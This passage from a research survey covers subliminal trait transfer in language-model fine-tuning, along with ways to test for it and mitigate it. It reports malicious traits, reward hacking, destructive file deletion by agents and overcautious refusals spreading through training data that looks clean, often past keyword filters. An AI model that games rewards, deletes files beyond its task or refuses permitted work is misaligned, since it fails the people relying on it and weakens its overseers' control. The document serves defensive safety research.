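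The evidence is from a small dataset and one kind of coding task, and the researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models hack today. Still, it shows that scoring only the final answers can miss an inherited trait. Under "being useful comes first", a model might consider leaving out the kidney warning to make its answer more direct, but then include it. The final answer would score well on both objectives, and a search for phrases from the steering prompt would find nothing. Training on the reasoning could still make the policy more likely to consider dropping warnings.

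### Statistical traces in unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. A teacher model receives a system prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats" and continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model then trains on the numbers without the system prompt. Afterwards, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, and may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" A playful tone in a trained policy therefore doesn't prove that its training text was playful.

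Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a Qwen2.5 model. In their best-known example, the teacher preferred owls, and the student picked up that preference from numbers the teacher generated. The same method can transfer unsafe behaviour.

Deleting a steering prompt before training creates similar conditions. But a stance is usually milder than an obsession, and answers to users contain far more meaning than lists of numbers.

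Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how an unrelated response can carry a trace of the prompt. For a response y to a prompt x, they define the preference gap as

G(y) = log π₀(y | x, s) − average of log π₀(y | x, n) over several neutral system prompts n.

If the plain prompt is the only neutral one, G is the negative logarithm of the importance ratio. The very full ibuprofen answer has a ratio of e⁻¹⁰, so its gap G is 10.

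A single response can have a positive or negative gap. Averaged over responses sampled under s, however, the gap equals

average of KL( π₀(· | x, s) ‖ π₀(· | x, n) ) over the neutral prompts,

which is positive whenever s changes the distribution of responses. Any steering prompt that has an effect therefore leaves some trace in its samples on average. This proof covers unselected samples, though. A developer who keeps only the responses that were about as likely under the plain prompt could remove most of the average gap.

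Liu and colleagues then measure how far the student moves along a trait direction, which they derive from the difference between the model's behaviour under the trait prompt and under neutral prompts. Each training example moves the student by a small amount related to the example's gap, plus an amount the gap does not explain. The student drifts towards the trait if the total movement related to the gaps is larger than the rest of the movement.

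Suppose each example pushes the student towards the trait by 0.05 units on average, with independent random variation of 1 unit. After 100 examples, the total push is 5 and the typical variation is √100 = 10, so the variation hides the trait. After 10,000 examples, the total push is 500 and the typical variation is only 100.

In their experiments, an example's gap barely predicted the effect of a single update, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. After 200 training steps, groups of examples with larger gaps moved the student further, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.85, though each of these rests on only ten training runs. When the teacher's prompt made it malicious, ordinary fine-tuning on the numbers it generated led the student to give misaligned answers 29.55% of the time. Sorting the examples by gap separated strong from weak transfer clearly in the Qwen model, but much less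 clearly in the Llama model.

### What carries the trace

Researchers have several explanations for where the trace lies. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), one earlier study found it in rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the loss removed most of the transfer. Another study found that adding a steering vector to the teacher's activations has much the same effect as its system prompt, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

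*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether the frequencies of the teacher's numbers are enough to transfer the trait. Replacing the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier experiments with larger, instruction-tuned models had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers across responses sharply reduced transfer. The trace therefore seems to take different forms in different models, so a developer could not reliably find it by looking for one kind of pattern.

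Tang and colleagues also tested how much the surrounding context matters. Their teachers, which they had fine-tuned rather than prompted to prefer dogs, continued lists that began with 10 to 20 example numbers. They trained students on the same continuations, some with the examples still in the prompt and others with the examples deleted. Across 102 teachers, deleting the examples roughly halved the average transfer. After two passes through the data, for example, compared with control students, the student's probability of naming a dog had risen by 6.2 percentage points instead of 11.6.

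The deleted examples were random numbers that contained no trace of the preference. Students apparently learn the trait more easily when the teacher's text appears in its original context. Deleting a steering prompt also changes the context but leaves the user's question in place, so it would not necessarily halve transfer. Even with the examples deleted, transfer still occurred for nearly every teacher.

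The training method also affects transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). When Tang and colleagues trained all the weights instead, they found no transfer with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at any of eight learning rates, but they did find it with plain gradient descent. LoRA is therefore not necessary for transfer, though full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser may transfer less.

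Training on a teacher's token probabilities can transfer a trait with little text. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with on-policy distillation, a few hundred distinct samples, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 samples. The student wrote the text itself, so the trait came entirely from the teacher's probabilities. Subliminal learning can therefore still occur when the policy writes its own training responses, as in on-policy context distillation.

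### More data makes the trait clearer

In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how transfer grows with the amount of data. They gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and had it write only numbers. They then trained students on 10,000 to 40,000 of its responses and asked the students 300 open questions.

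| Training data | Unsafe answers, language-model judges | Unsafe answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 responses | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 responses | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 responses | 33.7% | 38.0% |

When asked for a wish, the student trained on 20,000 responses answered with ending global poverty, while the one trained on 40,000 answered with removing the laws that restricted it. The students' probability of opening with a refusal on a set of harmful requests barely changed, so checking refusals alone would not have revealed this change.

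Dong and colleagues found that animal and plant preferences transferred more strongly when more of the training responses were unique, with the total held at 60,000 rows. The transferred preference also became more specific. With 1,000 unique responses, the student's preference for the teacher's animal rose more than its preference for any other animal for only 2 of 16 teachers, compared with 14 of 16 at 40,000. With few unique responses, for instance, a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions.

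A pilot with a few hundred examples may miss a trait that appears in the full training run. It is also hard to estimate how many ordinary answers would match 10,000 lists of numbers. A long answer usually has a larger preference gap, but much of that gap may reflect the stance the developer deliberately selected.

Ordinary answers can also carry hidden traces of a teacher's traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to be very good at counting letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to general instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. This trait was a skill that came from fine-tuning, not a system prompt, but the result shows that the effect extends beyond lists of numbers.

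### Transfer to related traits

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, looked for changes in the student beyond the trait in the teacher's prompt. They gave teachers system prompts that expressed a love of particular colours, cities or animals, 30 of each. They measured how much the log-probability of each possible answer rose after the student trained on unrelated text.

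In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of those cases, that answer was closely related to the favourite. When the teacher's favourite was vermilion, the student's log-probability, relative to a control student, rose by 10.89 for "red", 6.21 for "scarlet" and only 0.16 for "vermilion". The answer with the largest gain is not necessarily the student's most likely answer.

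The same may happen with stances. A policy trained on responses sampled with the steering prompt "avoiding harm comes first" might refuse harmless requests, add moral advice or hedge its statements of fact, even if the prompt contained no such instructions. No experiment has mapped the neighbours of a stance, as Zhao and Zhong did for vermilion.

Fine-tuning can change preferences even when the teacher has no special trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found such shifts, and their size depended strongly on how probable the trait was before training. A change after training therefore doesn't prove that the steering prompt caused it.

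### Agents that learned to delete

When a model acts through tools, an inherited trait can affect its actions as well as its words. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "purge", and trained a student on the rest. The test tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, allowed deletion but did not require it.

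They used two controls to separate the trait from the visible format of the plans. One student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks as the deleting teacher, but with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one, such as archiving a file. The table compares these students with the untrained model. In the multi-step setting, the models could investigate before acting.

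| Model | Destructive first action, single plan | Destructive first action, several steps | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The single-plan results reflect both the visible format of the teachers' plans and the trait. The plans were short and usually contained one action, which taught the students to act immediately. This alone made destructive first actions more common, even when the teacher had no preference for deletion. Once the students could investigate, the controls' first actions nearly returned to normal, but the deleting teacher's student remained far more destructive. Its single-plan rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs.

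In the three runs, filtering removed 84, 39 and 68% of the deleting teacher's plans, and some tasks disappeared from the data. Dang and colleagues suggest that the pattern of surviving tasks could itself carry information about the trait, although transfer persisted in larger models where the filter kept most of the data. Selecting responses by objective scores could create similar patterns. If selection keeps full answers only for low-risk questions, for example, the policy may learn from what is missing, even though no single response shows it.

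They also trained a teacher to delete only when a trigger phrase was present, and its students did not inherit this behaviour. But the teacher had learned the trait only weakly, deleting in 18 to 64% of cases with the trigger. The result may therefore be weak evidence about conditional traits in general, including whether a stance tied to one topic transfers less.

### How far transfer depends on a shared base model

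Cloud and colleagues found that traits transferred mainly between models fine-tuned from the same base model. Their theoretical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

In later experiments too, a shared base model greatly strengthened the effect, but some also showed transfer without one. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from another model family learned nothing about counting from the teacher's answers, with 9.5% accuracy compared with 9.3% for a control. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one.

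Tang and colleagues found small effects between models that differed in initial weights, training data, size or architecture. When the Pythia teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The share was 19% when the two had different initial weights and saw their training data in a different order. Among the students that passed this test, the median rise in probability was 35.3 percentage points when the teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed.

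More data can sometimes make up for a difference between the teacher and student models. Dong and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, then trained a Gemma student on 100,000 of the teacher's number-only responses. The student ranked GPT as its most likely identity, even though the training data contained no model names.

When developers use steering prompts, the model that writes the responses and the policy trained on them usually start with identical weights, the condition that most favours transfer of traits. Training on text from another model gives some protection against statistical traces, but visible phrases and reasoning can still affect any model trained on them, as happened with GPT-4o in the coding experiment.

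### Whether opposed stances cancel

Most of these experiments give the teacher one strong trait. Two related results give little evidence that when a developer samples under several opposed stances, the traces those stances leave cancel out.

Zhao and Zhong put two favourite colours in one teacher prompt and measured how strongly each appeared in the student. They called a pair opposed if the two colours shifted the model's activations in roughly opposite directions, and aligned if the shifts were similar. One colour rose above the control while the other fell below it in 58% of opposed pairs, compared with 22% of aligned pairs. This setup differs from steering, however, where each response comes from a prompt with only one stance.

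Dong and colleagues prompted a teacher to have a favourite animal and a favourite plant. The preference named first transferred more strongly. Mixing data from both prompt orders helped both preferences appear and made their transfer more balanced, though these preferences don't conflict.

None of the studies described above samples each response under one of several opposed stances, selects responses by their scores on the objectives, and trains on the result, so it is an open question whether the traces would cancel, average or add up.

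If the pushes in Liu and colleagues' account added up, whether they cancelled would depend on the selected data rather than on the prompts. Suppose the near-refusal, guarded, balanced and very full stances push the policy by −2, −1, +1 and +2 on a scale from caution to fullness. Equal numbers of responses from each stance would give a total push of zero. In the earlier filtering example, the responses that passed the harmlessness threshold were about 40% near-refusal, 37% guarded, 21% balanced and 2% very full. Their average push would be −0.92, close to the −1 from training only on guarded responses. Selecting the same trade-off for every question would make the data even less balanced.

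Effects that all the prompts share would not cancel even with equal numbers. Each of the four matched prompts for medicine questions mentions a conflict between being useful and avoiding harm. If this makes the model slightly more likely to look for such conflicts, all four sets of responses push the policy the same way. The policy might then warn about trade-offs in questions that have none, such as how to store a thermometer.

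## Testing for inherited traits and limiting them

Training text that looks clean can still change a policy, so a developer has to test the trained policy's behaviour for inherited traits. The test must separate the effect of the steering prompts from the effect of fine-tuning in general, and detecting a small increase in a trait takes hundreds of responses.

### What to measure

For each steering prompt, the developer lists the traits it is meant to encourage and those it might encourage unintentionally. "Avoiding harm comes first" is meant to encourage caution, but may also encourage refusing harmless requests or hedging plain facts. "Being useful comes first" may encourage leaving out warnings. The list should include related traits, since a teacher model's strong preference for vermilion led mainly to a preference for red in its student model.

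Some implied traits are hard to guess. To find them, the developer can ask the original model a few hundred questions on unrelated topics, such as recipes or train tickets, with and without each steering prompt. A judge can then describe how the answers differ. If the cautious prompt leads to warnings about hot pans, the developer adds unneeded warnings to the list.

The developer then measures every listed trait under the plain prompt, before and after training, on questions that aren't in the training data. If the model reasons before answering, the judge should read the reasoning too.

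Some test questions should resemble the training data, because a trait may appear only in answers to such questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to their generic questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

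Further training on harmless data reduced such effects but did not remove them. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. The model then seemed aligned in standard tests, but when a system prompt asked for answers in a code format, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

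Responses selected for a trade-off are far milder than poisonous recipes, but selecting them can also tie a stance to a topic. The developer should therefore report results by topic, because a trait that appears in 9% of answers on a topic that makes up a tenth of the test would raise the overall rate by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Control policies

Fine-tuning alone can shift a model's behaviour, so the developer also needs a control policy trained on the same number of samples, drawn without steering prompts and chosen by the same rule. The developer trains further policies, each without the responses from one steering prompt, and adds responses from the other prompts to keep the amount of data the same.

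Suppose the original model adds an unneeded warning to 2% of its answers, the plain control to 2.5% and the steered policy to 5%. If leaving out the prompt "avoiding harm comes first" lowers the steered policy's rate to 2.6%, while leaving out "being useful comes first" lowers it only to 4.9%, the harm-avoidance prompt is probably the source of the extra warnings.

If two prompts cause the same trait, leaving out only one of them changes little. "Avoiding harm comes first" and "avoiding harm counts somewhat more" are an obvious pair to leave out together. The plain control will also differ from the steered policy in its trade-off, because plain samples cover less of the range of trade-offs. Questions with no conflict between the objectives, such as how to store a thermometer, help to separate an unwanted habit from the caution the developer chose.

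With four steering prompts, this plan takes six training runs, and each should ideally be repeated because results can vary widely between runs. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls raised a Qwen student's preference for owls from 1.1% to an average of 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points between runs. A developer on a small budget can start with the steered policy and the plain control, then do the leave-one-out runs only if a trait has increased.

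### How many responses to collect

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the developer needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

responses from each policy. Here z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 2% to 5%,

n = 2.8² × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585.

With 600 responses from each policy, the developer would expect the trait about 12 times before the rise and 30 times after it, few enough for a person to read every case. With 100 responses, the expected counts are 2 and 5, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

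Testing 20 traits at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average when none of them has changed. Dividing the 5% by 20 prevents most false alarms but raises z₁ to 3.02 and n to about 1,110.

The formula also assumes that responses are independent, but answers to the same question tend to be alike. If each question gets m answers and the correlation between them is c, the required number of responses grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 questions ten times each and notes that its confidence intervals treat the 480 answers as independent. With a correlation of 0.1, those answers would carry as much information as about 253 independent ones. Asking 600 different questions once each is therefore better than asking 60 questions ten times each. Giving both policies the same questions also makes the comparison more precise.

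### Milder prompts and cleaner data

If the test finds an inherited trait, the developer can first try changing the steering prompts. A milder prompt changes the distribution of responses less, so the fine-tuned model should inherit less of the trait, but the candidates will also be less varied. Positive wording may also help, such as "Explain who is most at risk" instead of "don't be overcautious", because it describes the content the developer wants without mentioning a fault. Both ideas are only proposals, since none of the trait-transfer experiments described here compares milder with stronger prompts, or positive with negative wording.

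Removing the reasoning before training, as suggested by the reward-hacker experiment, is also untested and would produce a policy that answers without reasoning. Rewriting the reasoning avoids that problem but may leave statistical traces. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trait survived paraphrasing when teacher and student were the same model.

Filtering is not reliable by itself. A keyword filter did not stop agents from inheriting a habit of deleting files, and Liu and colleagues cite another study in which filtering failed at scale. Dropping the responses with the largest preference gap per token is more promising, since groups of examples with smaller gaps transferred less in their Qwen experiments. But the unusual answers that the steering prompts were meant to produce are also likely to have large gaps.

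Sampling from a different base model has better support. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen students on number sequences from malicious teachers, choosing the 10,000 sequences that the student scored as most typical of the malicious prompt. With a Qwen teacher, 45.2% of the student's answers were misaligned, and with a Gemma teacher none were. A Llama teacher produced 0.4%, but this is weak evidence because the Llama teacher barely affected a Llama student either. The drawback of using a different base model is that the policy learns that model's style and mistakes.

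### Limiting drift along a trait direction

Liu and colleagues also developed a countermeasure that acts during training, called corridor regularization. They choose a fixed set of answers whose log-probabilities reveal the trait, and combine the changes in those log-probabilities since the start of training into one number, the drift δ. Training then minimises

fine-tuning loss + λ · [max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)²].

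While δ stays between the two limits, training proceeds as usual. Outside them, the penalty grows with the square of the excess and pushes the policy back. The table shows how often Qwen students displayed each trait.

| Trait | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
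| Malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |

The Qwen students lost at most 0.14 percentage points of accuracy on the number task. Llama students lost 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal experiments. A general penalty on the KL divergence from the original model lowered accuracy by about 12 points when it was strong enough to reduce malicious answers as much.

The method needs access to the model's weights and a trait that the developer can name in advance. Liu and colleagues warn that longer training might get around a fixed measure. Steering prompts are also meant to move the policy towards the chosen stance, and a corridor built from "avoiding harm comes first" would resist that movement. It would be better to limit only the side effect, such as unneeded warnings, although this may still hold back some wanted caution if the two directions overlap.

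### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer requests the unwanted trait in the training prompt and drops that request when the model is in use. Two groups independently developed the idea and published it in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to school mathematics problems in capitalized Spanish and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. When the training examples carried no instruction, the model learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When every example carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it learned to use Spanish but not capitals.

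The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the target option's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the option's current probability. Suppose we treat the choice of language as one option, and Spanish has a probability of 0.001 under the plain prompt and 0.98 with the instruction. The instruction then reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.999 to 0.02, while the push towards capitals stays large.

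Tan and colleagues used the same approach to reduce emergent misalignment. They trained models on insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". All three datasets caused broad misalignment without the prompt, which greatly reduced it while still letting the models learn the narrow behaviour. The prompt's content mattered, as a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention faulty code gave no protection. They also found early signs that inoculation reduces subliminal learning.

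*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller open models on hard-coded programs, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy about mathematics and toxic replies on Reddit. Every training example in the coding test was a hack, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

One proposed rule is to choose the prompt that most strongly elicits the unwanted trait from the model before it is trained. In four cases, how strongly a prompt elicited the trait correlated with how well it inoculated the model, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for a Qwen base model, in which no prompt produced any hacking. Wording could also matter a great deal. Telling the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution were correct made the prompt much less effective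 against sycophancy.

AI companies already use the method. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Riché and colleagues cite a 75 to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment from reward hacking during Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. However, Africa and Holmes cite only partial protection against reward hacking itself.

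For responses sampled with steering prompts, the inoculation prompt should name only the unwanted trait. Suppose the selected answers about ibuprofen balance the objectives well but often open with an apology. The developer would replace the steering prompt with "Always open with an apology" for training. Keeping the steering prompt, "avoiding harm comes first", could teach the policy to make the chosen trade-off only when that instruction is present. This use of inoculation prompts is untested.

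### How the trait can return

An inoculated model has usually still learned the trait, and a suitable prompt can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in the training format. They also trained it with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt. In nine of ten runs, the model then almost never called itself Hitler without a system prompt, but it did so nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

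A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under very similar prompts. The source of the training data matters too. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on answers written by a Qwen model. With the self-written answers, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered any misaligned answers. This is encouraging for steered responses, which the policy also writes itself, but training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way.

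Dubiński and colleagues also found that keeping the reasoning in the training data weakened these triggers. Keeping it may therefore help after inoculation, but it can spread the trait when a steering prompt has been deleted. A developer who combines the two methods should test versions with and without the reasoning.

Users may also write triggers on purpose. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to show the unwanted behaviour on request. The developer should therefore test an inoculated policy under the inoculation prompt, its paraphrases, its opposite and the product's real system prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best brought a trait back put the model in an internal state close to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. Similarity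 between internal states predicted triggers better than similarity between texts did, so the developer can use it to find more test prompts.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further round of training meant to remove the trigger. This round restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

### Whether any fixed prompt would do

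Part of the benefit may not depend on the prompt's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that a model trained with any fixed prompt can learn to display what it learned only when that prompt is present. Everything it learned, including the traits the developer wanted, then looks weaker without the prompt.

One of their seven experiments closely resembles the steering procedure. They told a Qwen2.5 model to answer in French and playfully, then trained it on the answers under a different prompt. They wanted the trained model to keep the French but not the playfulness. An inoculation prompt against playfulness suppressed both traits. Irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about bismuth, also suppressed some traits partly or fully. When they used thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, most of the French returned and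 playfulness rose only slightly.

Rephrasing also brought back the unwanted trait in most of their other experiments. Irrelevant prompts had a moderate effect in several of these, but in a repeat of the Spanish and capitals test they strengthened both traits on unrelated questions. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation has a real effect on the trait it names, but that the share due to having a fixed prompt varies widely.

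A developer who tries inoculation should therefore also train a policy with an irrelevant prompt of similar length. If there are several prompts, shuffling them among the examples is another good control. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) used this control when training a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asking it for unbiased answers. The model gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time after training with correct labels, 49.4% with shuffled labels and 49.8% with no labels, so the meaning of the labels mattered. It had scored 82.0% before any training on the articles, so the labels prevented only part of the damage.

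### Stratified inoculation, adapters and new tokens

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, the model is never trained on the wanted behaviour without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with stratified inoculation. They pair a small group of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In their main tests, 5% of the examples were clean, and these were repeated to make up 25% of the training data.

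Across six pairs of traits, the models showed the unwanted trait less often under unrelated prompts than after ordinary inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples helped even when the repeats kept the inoculation prompt, but varying the prompts helped further.

Mistakenly treating a tainted example as clean made the unwanted trait noticeably more common, while inoculating a clean example did little harm. Developers should therefore inoculate any doubtful response. Plain samples that a judge finds free of the trait could serve as clean examples if they also show the wanted trade-off.

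Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They train this adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, train a second adapter on the real data, and then discard the first. This can suppress traits that no prompt brings out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. It also left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did. But the basic version kept less of the wanted trait, and the confidence intervals across their nine tests were too wide to show how large the overall improvement was.

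Africa and Holmes compared several of these methods, with reckless advice about extreme sports as the unwanted trait and historical background as the wanted one. Stratified inoculation leaked less of the unwanted trait and kept more of the wanted one than ordinary inoculation, rephrased inoculation or adapters. Users could still bring the unwanted trait back by typing the inoculation prompt, which made 32% of a Qwen model's answers misaligned. Their method uses a newly trained token that users can't type and that the developer removes before release. It lowered that rate to 0.1%, but failed against sycophancy and harassment, which are more like the side effects of a conversational stance than reckless sports advice is.

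### Recontextualization

Azarbal and colleagues introduced recontextualization in 2025. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the developer samples answers with an instruction against misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers paired with an instruction that allows it. For a coding task, the sampling prompt might be "Write a general solution, even if a test fails", and the training prompt "Passing the tests is all that matters". The model learns to write an honest program even when the prompt allows a hack, which should make honest programs more likely when the prompt doesn't mention hacking.

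Recontextualization also changes the prompt between sampling and training, but it replaces the sampling prompt with a more permissive one, whereas the steering procedure deletes it. Tan and colleagues cite recontextualization as effective against specification gaming in reinforcement learning, in which a model meets its objective as written but not as intended.

To stop a policy from dropping safety warnings, a developer could sample with "include every warning that matters" and train with "you may leave out warnings". This is only a proposal. The model's reasoning needs checking here too, because a model told to avoid a behaviour may discuss it at length. Irrelevant training prompts are again a useful control, since a researcher commenting on Riché and Warncke's post reported that such prompts had similar effects in a couple of recontextualization experiments.

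### From symptom to remedy

The last column of the table shows how far each remedy has been tested.

| Symptom in the trained policy | Likely cause | First remedy to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock openings or an unrequested tone | Phrases that the selected responses share | Reword the steering prompt and sample again | Used in RLCD |
| Answers mention rules that nobody gave | Steering text left in the training data | Inspect the tokenized examples and discard those affected | Proposed |
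| Reasoning considers unwanted behaviour, but answers look clean | Reasoning sampled under the steering prompt | Train on the answers alone | Proposed |
| A trait rises, but the training text shows no sign of it | Statistical traces | Limit drift, or sample from a different base model | Tested mainly on number sequences |
| A trait rises on one topic only | Selection favoured one stance on that topic | Rebalance the responses for that topic | Proposed |
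| An inoculated trait returns under unrelated prompts | The model never saw the wanted behaviour without the inoculation prompt | Stratified inoculation | Tested on six pairs of traits |
| The wanted trade-off fades without the inoculation prompt | The policy has tied it to that prompt | Rephrase the prompt many times | Tested, but often revives the unwanted trait |
| The plain control shows the same rise | Fine-tuning itself, or a scorer that rewards the trait | Correct the rubric or the selection rule | Proposed |
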